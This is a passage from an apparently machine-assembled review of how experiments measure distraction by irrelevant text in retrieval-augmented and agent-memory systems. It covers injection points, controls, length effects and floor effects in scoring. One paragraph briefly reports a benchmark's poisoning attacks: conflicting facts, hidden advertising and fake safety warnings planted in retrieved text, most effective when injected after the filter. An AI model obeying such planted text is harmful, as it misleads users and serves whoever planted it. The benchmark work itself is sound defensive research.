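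Amiraz and colleagues go further and argue that distraction is an "intrinsic characteristic" of a passage that depends little on the model. Their evidence is that different models rank passages similarly, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.76 (1 would mean identical rankings). This shows a shared tendency, but the claim seems too strong. In one of their examples, the question is which film has the song "On the Road Again" (the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*), and the distractor mentions *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception. This passage scored 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Falcon gave the wrong film even with the evidence in the prompt.

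Distractors chosen because they fool one model may be easy for another. If an experimenter selects them using system A and then compares A with B, the comparison favors B. Jia and Liang avoid this problem by picking distractor sentences separately for each model, but this means that each model is tested on different sentences.

### Where the noise enters

In a RAG system, an experimenter can inject noise at any of the stages text passes through before the model reads it. In *SafeRAG*, Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025) compared adding noise to the searchable collection, to the passages the retriever returned, and to the passages left after a filter had removed or shortened some of them. Noise added after the filter goes straight into the final prompt.

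Noise in the collection may never reach the model, because the retriever returns a distractor only if it outranks real evidence, or at least the other irrelevant passages. Liang and colleagues estimate that their noise had about a 50% chance of not being retrieved, even though they designed it to resemble the question. Random passages would be retrieved even less often. A few hundred of them in a collection of 20 million passages, the size of Cao and colleagues', would seldom rank in the top ten for any question, so the noisy prompts would be almost the same as the clean ones.

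The SafeRAG test used 100 questions based on Chinese news reports, and each question had at least eight passages of evidence. To create what they call "silver noise", Liang and colleagues took the statement in the evidence that best matched the question and had a language model write ten passages around it. Each passage contains part of the answer, so the noise isn't strictly irrelevant. It does harm by repeating one fact in ten passages, which takes up space needed for other facts.

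To score each answer, a model judged which statements in a list the answer supported. Some statements were true and others had been altered. The resulting score is also called F1, but it measures how well the answer separates true statements from false ones, not word overlap. It fell at all three injection points as the share of noise rose.

Liang and colleagues also scored the retrieved text by averaging the share of evidence retrieved with the share of noise avoided. That score was lower when the noise was in the collection than when they injected it later. They attribute the difference to the 50% chance that the noise isn't retrieved. This can't be the whole explanation, because under their formula, not retrieving the noise should raise the score.

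For three other kinds of injected text (conflicting facts, hidden advertising and fake safety warnings that tell the model to refuse), the attacks worked best when the text was injected after the filter and worst when it was injected into the collection. The paper doesn't give such a ranking for noise, though one would expect the same order, since text injected late has fewer stages to get through.

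The effect of noise also depended on the retriever. It was smallest for a search that matched on both shared words and meaning and then reranked the results, and largest for a search by meaning alone. Amiraz and colleagues found that a reranker makes the top irrelevant passages more distracting. Both findings can hold if a reranker lets fewer distractors through but those that remain are more distracting. Liang and colleagues' noise was also repetitive, and they suggest that the combined search selected varied evidence over near-copies of one fact.

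With agent memory, noise can enter even earlier, in the write stream, as in the CraniMem experiment. *Rosetta Memory* instead puts the noisy entries directly into the store. The comparison system copies the whole store into the prompt, so every distractor reaches the model. In *MeMo*, the distractor documents become training data for the model that replaces the searchable collection.

Injecting noise into the collection or the write stream tests the whole system, including its ability to keep noise away from the model, while injecting it into the prompt tests how well the model handles noise it has been given. A two-point drop in the first kind of test may mean that the model saw almost no noise, so it is not comparable with a two-point drop in the second.

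### Adding distractors or replacing evidence

An experimenter can add distractors to the clean text, which keeps all the evidence. Alternatively, they can keep the amount of text fixed by replacing some of it with distractors, though this may remove some of the evidence.

Suppose a question needs two facts. The clean prompt has five passages, two with the facts (E1 and E2) and three with relevant background (B1, B2 and B3). The experimenter has three distractors (D1, D2 and D3).

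| Condition | Passages in the prompt | Facts available |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | E1, E2, B1, B2, B3 | Both |
| Three distractors added | E1, E2, B1, B2, B3, D1, D2, D3 | Both |
| Background replaced | E1, E2, D1, D2, D3 | Both |
| Three passages replaced at random (one possible outcome) | E1, B2, D1, D2, D3 | One |

A model that distractors never affect would answer correctly whenever the prompt has both facts and never otherwise. If three distractors are added, it scores 100% with and without them, so its gap is zero. If they instead replace three passages at random, only one of the ten possible choices leaves both E1 and E2 in the prompt. The model's average score falls to 10%, a gap of 90 points, although nothing has distracted it. Replacing one passage would lower the score to 60% and replacing two would lower it to 30%, so the results would look like distraction that grows with each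 added distractor.

Real models' scores fall less steeply, because the models can answer some questions from their training and many questions have more than one passage of evidence. But losing the evidence can still lower scores much more than distraction does. In another experiment, Amiraz and colleagues gave models prompts of five passages, some of which included a relevant passage and some of which didn't. Llama-3.1-8B, before any extra training, answered 56.7% of the Natural Questions items correctly when a relevant passage was present and 12.8% when it wasn't. On TriviaQA, it scored 86.4% and 39.8%. The two groups contain different questions, and those for which the search finds no relevant passage are probably harder, so the missing evidence probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Still, the gaps of 43.9 and 46.6 points are several times the 5.9 to 11.5 points by which a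 hard distractor lowered scores when the evidence stayed in the prompt.

Adding passages also makes the prompt longer. In the example, the noisy prompt has eight passages and the clean one has five, so any harm from the extra length becomes part of the gap between their scores. Replacing only the background passages avoids both problems, but the experimenter must know which passages are evidence, as HotpotQA's markings allow.

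It isn't always clear which method a study used. SafeRAG's noise test has a window of six passages, three of which are noise by default. If the window stays at six, at most three of the eight or more evidence passages can fit. The answer would then miss facts, and its score would fall, even if the model handled the noise perfectly.

Even when an experimenter only adds distractors to a collection, the distractors often replace other passages in the prompt. All the evidence is still in the collection, but the retriever returns a limited number of passages, so each distractor it picks takes a place that evidence might have had. The two conventional retrieval systems tested in *MeMo* return at most nine passages, and fewer if nine don't fit in the model's context window, so a single long distractor could push out several shorter passages.

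### How much noise, and in what order

Studies measure the amount of noise in units that are hard to compare. *Rosetta Memory* measures it by the number of noisy entries. Its noise test starts with a store that contains only the evidence for one question, then mixes in up to three noisy entries and shuffles the store. HotpotQA questions in this set-up need two pieces of evidence, so three noisy entries probably make up more than half of the store.

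The noisy entries rotate through irrelevant facts, stale facts (the evidence with a date, number or detail changed) and contradictions. If the rotation follows that order, the first entry is an irrelevant fact and the third is a contradiction, so a fall in F1 between one and three entries could come from the type of noise as easily as from the amount. The scores did not fall steadily as noise increased, which is not surprising with only 34 questions per dataset.

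The paper also reports its system's average gain over unprocessed memory across the four noise levels. On HotpotQA the gain was 4.4 to 13.1 F1 points, depending on the model that read the memory. This average cannot separate robustness to noise from general quality, because one of the four levels has no noise and a system that was simply better at every level would show the same kind of gain.

*MeMo* measures noise as a multiple of the evidence. The collection for BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions, has 1,775 evidence documents, and the one for MuSiQue, whose questions each combine two to four facts from Wikipedia, has 2,648. *MeMo* tests each collection with no distractor documents, with about one per evidence document, and with about two. The table shows the accuracy of the two conventional systems, NV-Embed-V2, which searches by meaning, and HippoRAG2, which searches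 a graph of linked facts.

| System | Benchmark | No distractors (%) | One per evidence document (%) | Two per evidence document (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Embed-V2 | BrowseComp-Plus | 56.89 | 50.67 | 49.44 |
| NV-Embed-V2 | MuSiQue | 42.30 | 37.47 | 33.03 |
| HippoRAG2 | BrowseComp-Plus | 62.33 | 56.11 | 50.78 |
| HippoRAG2 | MuSiQue | 47.33 | 42.17 | 41.70 |

The effect of adding a second distractor per evidence document varied by dataset and system. HippoRAG2 lost another 5.33 points on BrowseComp-Plus but only 0.47 on MuSiQue. On BrowseComp-Plus, HippoRAG2 and NV-Embed-V2 have the same drop with one distractor per evidence document, so they would have seemed equally robust if testing had stopped there. With two, HippoRAG2's drop is 11.55 points and NV-Embed-V2's is 7.45. MeMo was tested with at most one distractor per evidence document, because processing more documents for its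 training would have cost too much.

Even in the "no distractors" column, the collections contain documents irrelevant to the question being asked. All the questions in a benchmark share one collection, so a BrowseComp-Plus question with about six evidence documents is searched against a collection that also holds well over a thousand documents meant for other questions. When the same answering model received only the evidence for each question, it scored 79.67% on BrowseComp-Plus, 17 points above HippoRAG2's "clean" score. Some of that difference comes from evidence the search missed, and some may come from the irrelevant documents already in the collection.

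For each question, Shao and colleagues keep the evidence fixed and add 0, 100, 200, 300 or 400 irrelevant chat sessions to the agent's memory. The questions come mainly from LongMemEval, a benchmark that tests whether an assistant remembers earlier chats. The added sessions are complete conversations, some on similar topics, and they count as irrelevant because the benchmark doesn't mark them as evidence for that question. On average the evidence takes up 1.2 sessions, and the full history grows from about 4,200 tokens to just over a million. With 400 added sessions, there are more than 300 irrelevant sessions for every session of evidence, compared with two distractors per evidence document in MeMo's hardest test.

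Because agents can search the memory more than once, Shao and colleagues count an answer as a success only if it is correct and took at most two memory calls. HippoRAG, an earlier version of HippoRAG2, usually searches once. Its success rate with Qwen3-32B fell from 82.6% with no added sessions to 63.5% with 400. LiCoMemory, which can follow links over several searches, went from 78.6% to 78.5% with the same model. The evidence stayed in memory throughout, so deletion doesn't explain either change. HippoRAG returns a fixed number of items, and Shao and colleagues think its wrong answers are consistent with stronger competition for those places.

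With Qwen3-32B, HippoRAG was below 70% after the first 100 sessions, so the first quarter of the noise caused at least 12.6 of the 19.1 points lost. With the larger Qwen3-235B, it stayed above 70% until 300 sessions. A test with a single noisy condition can't show how early the score drops, and a test with 50 added sessions might rank systems differently from one with 400.

Other memory systems did far worse. With Qwen3-8B, MemOS-text succeeded on 51.6% of a smaller set of questions when its memory held only evidence, and on 2.4% after 400 sessions. The drops for HippoRAG and LiCoMemory were smaller on LoCoMo, another set of questions about long conversations, than on LongMemEval, so the effect of a given number of irrelevant sessions depends on the benchmark.

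Experiments also need to control the order of the text, since models use evidence better in some positions than in others. If the evidence always comes first in the clean condition and fifth in the noisy one, position causes part of the gap in scores. Amiraz and colleagues tested each pair of passages in both orders and averaged the results. Wu and colleagues put the evidence in the middle of the list, which they considered the harder and more realistic case. In a write stream, order also affects which items stay in memory. In CraniMem's buffer, for example, distractors that get past the gate can push out evidence stored before them but not evidence that arrives later.

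## Did the noise cause the drop, and which part of the system failed?

A system can score lower in the noisy condition for reasons other than distraction. The longer prompt may be harder to use regardless of its content, or the experimenter's code may have built the wrong prompt. Researchers test for these causes with controls, which are extra runs that change one thing at a time.

### Checking that the clean condition is clean

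The simplest control is to run the noise-making procedure with the amount of noise set to zero. The score should match the clean score, apart from random variation between runs. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) describes a test that failed this check. The test gives a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, three retrieved passages per question and replaces zero, one, two or all three with false versions. Because the passages are false rather than irrelevant, the size of the effect is weak evidence about distraction, but the errors in the procedure could occur in any noise test.

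In the first version of the paper, the model answered each question twice, once from the original passages and once from a copy that had gone through the altering procedure. With zero alterations requested, the two prompts should have been identical, but the model got 78.2% of answers right from the originals and 69.4% from the copies. The gap arose because a rounding error made the code alter at least one passage every time, so even the "zero" copies contained a false passage. Fasolino had attributed the gap to randomness in the model's output and a strict scoring rule. In the rebuilt test, the two sets of prompts gave 115 and 114 correct answers.

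The error may also have produced the first version's finding that altering the numbers in one passage did no more harm than altering none. In both conditions, 10.2% of answers went from right to wrong. Similar results would be expected if both conditions had one altered passage. Fasolino instead suggested that two true passages could outweigh a false one.

The procedure also made fewer changes than requested. When the rule for numbers was supposed to alter all three passages, it did so in only 6% of cases, probably because many passages contained no suitable number. The new version therefore groups the results by how many passages the procedure actually altered. The rate at which right answers turned wrong was 0.4% with no altered passages, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. In the first version, which grouped results by the number requested, the rate for three was 34.0%.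 The two rates for three are not strictly comparable because the rebuilt test differs in other ways too, such as fixed random seeds, but the first version probably understated the harm by counting changes that never happened.

Grouping by what was applied also has a weakness, because the groups contain different questions. A question whose passages have many changeable details is more likely to end up in the three-passage group. This is one reason Fasolino withdrew an earlier ranking of the altering rules. The rules made different numbers of changes, and their effects were too similar to tell apart in three new sets of runs.

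Distractor tests have the same problem when noise injected into a collection or a write stream never reaches the model.

### Closed-book and irrelevant-only controls

In a closed-book control, the model answers with no passages, which shows how many questions it can answer from its training alone. In an irrelevant-only control, it gets distractors but no evidence. Dai and colleagues compared these two conditions in a small experiment with LLaMA-2.

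In Fasolino's test, the model scored 83.7% closed-book, 77.6% with clean passages and 0% with irrelevant passages only. The fall to 0% shows that the model followed its prompt, not that irrelevant text made it unable to answer. The prompt told it to answer only from the passages and to reply "Not enough information" if they didn't settle the question. It gave that reply in all 147 runs, and the scoring rule counted each one as wrong. Amiraz and colleagues' distraction score treats abstaining as the correct reply to an irrelevant passage, so the same replies would get the best possible score under that measure.

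The closed-book score should also be interpreted cautiously because this condition used a different prompt, as a model with no passages can't follow an instruction to answer only from them. Some of its 6.1-point lead over clean passages may come from the prompt rather than from any harm the passages did. The score does show that the model could answer most of these questions from its training, which makes them poorly suited to measuring the benefit of retrieval. Fasolino acknowledges that the design can't show how the system would handle unfamiliar facts.

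The wording of the prompt also affects an ordinary clean-versus-noisy gap. If noise pushes the evidence out of the prompt, a model allowed to use its own knowledge will still answer familiar questions, so its score will drop less than that of a model told to answer only from the passages, which will abstain. Yet retrieval failed equally badly in both cases. *RAGStress* (2026), a benchmark that degrades a RAG system's collection in several ways, uses a neutral prompt that doesn't warn the model to distrust the passages. It uses 700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. It reports each degraded score alongside the scores with clean retrieval and with no retrieval, which shows whether bad passages are worse than none.

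Another solution is to ask about things the model can't know. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, used LoCoMo, whose questions are about particular long conversations. GPT-5-mini answered each question with and without retrieved memories, and a second model judged whether the memories had improved the answer. The memories improved 79.0% of answers with the best of nine memory set-ups and 46.2% with the worst. On questions like these, a correct answer is fairly good evidence that the system found and used the memory.

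### Separating distraction from length

The noisy version of a HotpotQA prompt is longer than the clean version, with ten paragraphs instead of two. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect of extra length alone. They took short problems in arithmetic, coding and general knowledge and put filler between the facts and the question. In a separate check, they had two small open models recite the facts and the question word for word, to make sure the models could still find them.

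With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly at a length of 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than with the short prompts, so failure to find the text can't explain most of the drop. The essays might still have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces, and then with masked tokens, which the model cannot attend to but which keep the facts and the question far apart. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama lost 21.1 points on MMLU and 19.6 on a set of school arithmetic problems, and Mistral-7B lost 11.8 and 15.1. Scores still fell by as much as 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral when the spaces came before the facts, leaving the facts right next to the question, so distance wasn't the whole explanation either.

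Du and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which serves as a further control. They had Mistral copy out the relevant facts from the long prompt, then solve the problem from a new, short prompt containing only those facts. At about 26,000 tokens, its arithmetic score was 66.7% with this step and 35.5% without it. Mistral had been able to find the facts it needed in the long prompt, but it did much better at solving the problems once the other text was removed.

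Larger models lost much less. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on MMLU and 7.0 on arithmetic, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 on arithmetic. The Claude results are hard to use because the paper prints identical figures for two unrelated tasks. These models are all old now, and they differ so much that an experimenter can't subtract one model's length penalty from another's noise drop.

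Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes that masking isolates the effect of length. In Liu's test, a model must find one statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", in a long text. With neutral filler left visible, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 100% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When Liu masked the same filler, accuracy at that length fell by 46 points. Masking itself therefore lowers accuracy, probably because it creates long gaps between positions that the model never saw in training. Blank spaces also lower accuracy. On MMLU, the same model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with neutral text up to 4,096 tokens, and 36.0% with spaces up to the same length.

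This weakens the case that length alone causes the harm, but doesn't refute it. Finding a code is easier than solving a problem, and Liu has no MMLU results with visible neutral text beyond 4,096 tokens, the range where Du and colleagues found their largest losses. The control Liu recommends, visible neutral text at the same positions as the distractors, is still better than spaces or masking.

Liu also filled the same positions with statements in the same format as the evidence, and accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Most of this drop came from statements that gave the river a different code. These contradict the evidence, so they aren't irrelevant text. Some shorter prompts had no contradiction by chance, and accuracy on those stayed between 97% and 100%. Every prompt of 4,096 tokens or more had at least one contradiction, so the experiment can't show how much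 similar statements that don't contradict the evidence affect accuracy at those lengths.

For RAG, it is more useful to compare hard distractors with random ones of equal length. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 270 questions about long documents such as research papers and financial reports. Each prompt contains the source document alone or with two or four distractor documents. The random distractors are hard distractors taken from other questions, so both kinds have the same origin and much the same length. The table shows the share of answers that a judging model marked correct.

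| Model | Source alone | 2 random | 2 hard | 4 random | 4 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 0.763 | 0.767 | 0.737 | 0.748 | 0.707 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 0.733 | 0.722 | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.726 |
| grok-4.3 | 0.744 | 0.726 | 0.733 | 0.707 | 0.682 |

Four hard distractors lowered gpt-5-mini's score by 5.6 points, while four random ones lowered it by 1.5. Luo and colleagues can attribute the 4.1-point difference mainly to the shared topic. Without the random documents, a reader would have attributed all 5.6 points to the topic. The other two models don't show a consistent pattern. Gemini did slightly worse with four random documents than with four hard ones, so there is no sign that topical similarity caused its small drop.

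Experiments that shorten a prompt to see if the score improves can also be hard to interpret, because a cut can remove evidence along with distractors. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) compares naive cuts with cuts that account for which text is evidence, using the same samples for both.

### Finding the part that failed

Controls can show that noise caused a drop without showing which part of the system failed. In RAG, the retriever may miss the evidence, the packing step that assembles the prompt may leave it out, or the model may have it and still answer wrongly. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured each step on 500 SQuAD questions. Muthyam added noise by giving each retrieved passage a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of being replaced with a random one. The table shows averages across four configurations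 of the system. The last column, calculated from the published averages, divides F1 by the share of prompts that contained the answer.

| Passages replaced | Right source retrieved | Answer in the prompt | Exact match | F1 | F1 ÷ answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.711 | 0.672 | 0.421 | 0.548 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 0.639 | 0.604 | 0.373 | 0.485 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.561 | 0.541 | 0.339 | 0.442 | 0.82 |

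F1 fell by 0.106 between 10% and 30% noise, while the ratio in the last column barely changed. This suggests that the model used the evidence about as well as before but received it less often. The ratio is rough, since a model can score some F1 without the evidence, but it shows no sign that the model became more distracted.

The retriever did not get worse either. The noise procedure replaced passages containing the evidence after the retriever had found them. Raising each passage's chance of replacement from 10% to 30% lowers its chance of surviving from 0.9 to 0.7, a cut of 22%. The share of questions with the right source fell by a similar amount, 21%.

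The noise drop can't be calculated from these averages because Muthyam gives no matching average for zero noise. Only one of the four configurations has a published clean score, an F1 of 0.524, which fell to 0.489 at 20% noise. The paper's general no-noise results are not a suitable substitute. Muthyam averages them by the number of passages retrieved, and the highest F1 among them is 0.540, below the 0.548 at 10% noise, so the comparison would suggest that a little noise helps. The gap between F1 and exact match is also about twice as wide in the noisy runs as in the clean ones, so something besides the noise may have differed between the two sets of runs.

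Muthyam's clean runs include a failure of the opposite kind. In one configuration that retrieved five passages, 81.8% of prompts contained the answer, more than in any other configuration, yet F1 was only 0.242, compared with 0.556 with three passages. Muthyam suspects that the prompts were too long. The model cuts its input at 512 tokens and the question comes after the passages, so the question may have been cut from the longest prompts. A team that looked only at F1 might have tried to fix a retriever that was working well.

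Agent memory has an additional place to fail, because the system may have stored the evidence badly or not at all. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) locates the loss by running each question three times. The system first works normally. Then the experimenter hands the model the stored version of the evidence, and finally the original. If the three accuracies are *a*(normal), *a*(stored) and *a*(raw), the losses are:

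retrieval loss = *a*(stored) − *a*(normal)

construction loss = *a*(raw) − *a*(stored)

reader loss = 1 − *a*(raw)

They add up to 1 − *a*(normal), the gap between the system's score and a perfect one. For plain RAG, that gap averaged 0.450, and retrieval accounted for 0.364 of it, or 81%. For a memory made of notes, retrieval accounted for only 6% of the gap.

The same arithmetic could split a noise drop. The figures in this example are invented.

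| What the model receives | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the system retrieves | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| The stored evidence | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| The original evidence | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Of the 0.20 drop, 0.18 occurs when the system reads its memory (retrieval loss rises from 0.10 to 0.28) and 0.02 when it writes to memory (construction loss rises from 0.10 to 0.12). For CraniMem, the middle row would show whether distractors made the system lose or garble evidence.

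This method can mistake distraction errors for retrieval failures. If the experimenter supplies only the evidence, the prompt no longer contains distractors. A model that had retrieved the evidence but was misled by a distractor would then answer correctly, and its original error would be counted as a retrieval failure. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) avoids this problem in a similar test. Its ideal retriever returns the right answer together with its competitors, without marking which is right. The model still has to choose, so the test attributes any remaining errors to the model.

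Studies that sort errors in this way differ on where most of them occur. In the nine set-ups that Yuan and colleagues tested, the system failed to supply enough information for 11% to 46% of all questions, while the model had a relevant memory and still answered wrongly for only 4% to 8%. The first category includes facts the system never stored in enough detail, so it covers failures of storage as well as retrieval. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents defer too readily to what they remember about a user, found nearly the opposite pattern, with 61% to 62% of errors across three memory systems coming after the relevant memory had been retrieved. LoCoMo mostly tests whether a system can find a fact, whereas *MemSyco-Bench* also requires judging whether a memory should affect the answer. The results also depend on the memory system. When a memory conflicted with other evidence,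 74.1% of A-Mem's errors came after retrieval, while 95.7% of LightMem's were failures to retrieve.

Yuan and colleagues also report that changing the search method moved average accuracy, as judged by a language model, from 57.1% to 77.2%, but moved average token F1 only from 0.168 to 0.221. A noise drop of 0.05 in F1 could therefore correspond to a large change in how many answers are right.

### When retrieval and task success disagree

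Across the same nine set-ups, the share of retrieved memories that were relevant correlated almost perfectly with accuracy (0.98). In Reddy's household-task experiment, the two did not move together. Its retrieval measure is the share of up to five retrieved memories that record a successful attempt at the same or a closely related task. TraceRetain, Reddy's memory filter, has one version with fixed weights and another with weights tuned by a search. Success is counted out of 100 tasks.

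| Memory policy | Clean success | Noisy success | Clean precision (%) | Noisy precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 88 | 88 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep everything | 99 | 95 | 20.2 | 12.4 |
| Discard the oldest | 97 | 94 | 15.8 | 3.8 |
| TraceRetain, fixed weights | 99 | 96 | 16.1 | 15.4 |
| TraceRetain, tuned weights | 97 | 97 | 16.9 | 16.6 |

The top row is a control because an agent without a memory can't read the fake entries. It solved 88 tasks in both conditions, so the tasks themselves didn't get harder. Among the agents with a memory, noisy success differs by only three tasks, which is too few to rank the policies, but precision clearly separates them. Discarding the oldest entries left the agent with almost no useful memories, which measuring success alone would not have shown.

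But the loss of useful memories hardly affected the agent's work. Precision under that policy fell by three quarters, yet the agent solved only three fewer tasks. The model could solve most tasks without memory, so memory could help with only about a dozen. On 50 new tasks, the policy that kept everything had the highest precision, 45.2%, but solved 47, the fewest of any memory policy. Tuned TraceRetain had a precision of 29.2% and solved 49. A difference of two tasks means little, but it doesn't support the idea that higher precision brings more success. Reddy treats precision as a diagnostic and task success as the main result. Precision also suits this noise, because every fake entry records a failure and so counts as useless by definition.

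### Scores that rise under noise

Incidental changes in a system can also raise its noisy score. In *MEME*, Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026) tested memory systems on conversations in which facts change over time, with 0, 32,000 or 128,000 tokens of filler. One system, MD-flat, which keeps all its notes in a single text file, scored 0.40 with no filler, 0.45 with 32,000 tokens and 0.36 with 128,000.

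Jung and colleagues traced the improvement to the step that copies relevant notes out of the file. When the file was short, the copying model dropped the dates and labels, so a dated note about the user's car became a bare line of text. A second model, instructed to rely only on what it received, then refused to work out which facts came first. With more filler in the file, the copying model kept the dates, and the benefit of this change in format outweighed any harm from the filler. The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on the baseline. With 128,000 tokens of filler, the drop is 0.04 measured from the empty condition but 0.09 measured from the 32,000-token one.

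The same experiment showed that noise can lead to a system getting credit it doesn't deserve. Some questions ask about a fact that a later event has made uncertain, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A system that has lost the fact altogether will also reply that it doesn't know, and be marked correct. For a plain search system, these undeserved passes rose from 4 of 53 questions with no filler to 12 with 32,000 tokens of filler and 27 with 128,000. Jung and colleagues removed them by giving credit only if the system had also given the original fact correctly before the event.

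In *PERMA*, some noisy scores exceeded the clean ones for a different reason. Its noise is mainly messy conversation rather than irrelevant text. Users leave out details, switch languages or change their minds, and the assistant often has to ask what they mean. A user who mentions "that game" and then has to name it gives the memory system a clearer statement to store. MemOS, the highest-scoring system, retrieved an average of 709 tokens per question in the clean condition and 1,487 in the noisy one, and its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 81.1% to 85.3%. The paper attributes the gain to this longer, more detailed context.

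That account fits MemOS but not the benchmark as a whole. Of the seven retrieval and memory systems tested on single-topic questions, four, including MemOS, improved under noise and three got worse. The other three that improved gained 1.4 to 1.9 points, although the amount of text they retrieved changed by less than 2%.

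## Does a smaller drop mean a more robust system?

A small drop can mean that a system copes well with irrelevant text, or only that its clean score was low. F1 cannot fall below zero, so the drop can't exceed the clean score. A system that answers "yes" to every question has a drop of zero, because distractors can't change its answer. It would still get some HotpotQA questions right, since some of them have yes-or-no answers.

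### Floor effects in the CraniMem results

This problem appears in a milder form in Mody and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column of the table gives the relative drop, which is the noise drop divided by the clean score.

| System | Clean F1 | Noisy F1 | Noise drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 0.095 | 0.068 | 0.027 | 28% |
| Mem0 | 0.234 | 0.198 | 0.036 | 15% |
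| CraniMem | 0.323 | 0.312 | 0.011 | 3% |

Plain RAG looks more robust than Mem0 by noise drop but less robust by relative drop, because it lost more than a quarter of a very low score. CraniMem does best on both measures and has the highest noisy F1. The same is true against plain RAG on the other three models.

Plain RAG's own results show the problem more clearly:

| Model | Clean F1 | Noisy F1 | Noise drop | Relative drop |
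|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.095 | 0.068 | 0.027 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.175 | 0.096 | 0.079 | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.247 | 0.118 | 0.129 | 52% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.276 | 0.116 | 0.160 | 58% |

Models with higher clean scores have larger drops. Qwen2.5-7B has the smallest drop, but it also has the lowest F1 in both the clean and noisy conditions. Gemma's drop of 0.160 is larger than Qwen2.5-7B's clean score, so Qwen2.5-7B could not have dropped as much even if noise had reduced its F1 to zero.

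A small drop that arises because the clean score was already low is a floor effect. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* simulates such effects. As more scores pile up at the bottom of the scale, the measured difference between two groups shrinks towards zero and its confidence interval narrows. Statistical tests may then favor the conclusion that the groups are the same. If the clean score is very low, a small drop with a narrow interval is therefore not good evidence that the system is robust.

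One precaution is to leave out systems that can barely do the task. *PromptRobust* (2023), a benchmark that attacks models by altering the wording of their prompts, first tested the models on unaltered prompts and kept only the six that did well enough.

### Dividing by the clean score

*PromptRobust* also reports the relative drop, under the name Performance Drop Rate, because raw drops may not be comparable when models and tasks start from different scores. Other studies report the share of the score that remains, which is one minus the relative drop. Shi and colleagues do this for arithmetic, and *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025) does it for RAG.

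Dividing the drop by the clean score also corrects for differences in writing style. Suppose two systems each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly in the clean condition and 40 in the noisy one. One gives bare answers, which score 1 when right. The other wraps each answer in a sentence, so a right answer scores only 0.4. If wrong answers score 0, the terse system falls from 0.50 to 0.40 and the wordy one from 0.20 to 0.16. The noise drop is 0.10 for the terse system and 0.04 for the wordy one, although each system lost ten correct answers. The relative drop is 20% for both.

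But the relative drop treats zero as the lowest possible score, and the real floor may be higher. A model can pick up some F1 by guessing or by answering from its training. If plain RAG could score 0.05 (an invented figure) on every model without any useful passages, noise could remove only the part of the score above 0.05. That part would shrink by 60% for Qwen2.5-7B, 63% for Qwen2.5-Coder, 65% for Mistral and 71% for Gemma, and most of the difference between the models would disappear. A closed-book control would show where the floor is, but Mody and colleagues did not report one.

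Ratios are also unstable when the clean score is close to zero. With 100 questions, one more or one fewer correct answer in the clean run changes the clean F1 by about 0.01. That would move plain RAG's relative drop on Qwen2.5-7B from 28% to between 20% and 35%. Mem0 has a higher clean score, so its range would be narrower, from 12% to 19%.

The relative drop is undefined when the clean score is zero. A whole test rarely scores zero, but single questions often do, so averaging their relative drops is risky. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) describes another problem with such averages. A question whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.1 has a relative drop of 87.5%, while one whose score rises from 0.1 to 0.8 has a relative drop of −700%. The two changes cancel in raw points, but the two percentages average about −306%, which looks like a huge improvement.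 Dividing the average drop by the average clean score avoids this.

Dividing the drop by the clean score also doesn't guarantee that the result will be independent of the clean score. *RSPDBench* (2026) measured relative drops for image models on degraded satellite pictures. Models with higher clean scores tended to lose a larger share of their score when the pictures lost resolution, but a smaller share when the brightness scaling was off.

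### Why the choice of scale matters

*Discourse on measurement* describes the same problem in psychology, using a case where a treatment weakens memory equally in two groups but lowers the share of items they recall by different amounts. This can happen because recall doesn't rise in a straight line with the strength of a memory. The relation between token F1 and a system's underlying ability could also be nonlinear, so two systems with the same drop in F1 may not have been harmed equally.

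The paper *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives a general rule. If the lines for two groups don't cross on a graph of the results, some change of scale that keeps all the scores in order will remove the difference between their drops. Mem0 beats plain RAG in both conditions, so the lines don't cross, and which system lost more depends on the scale. Mem0 lost more in raw points, but plain RAG lost more on a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios.

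A smaller drop does indicate a more robust system when the two systems' lines cross. If system A scores higher in the clean condition and system B scores higher in the noisy one, A has lost more on any scale that keeps the scores in order.

### The noisy score alone, or both scores

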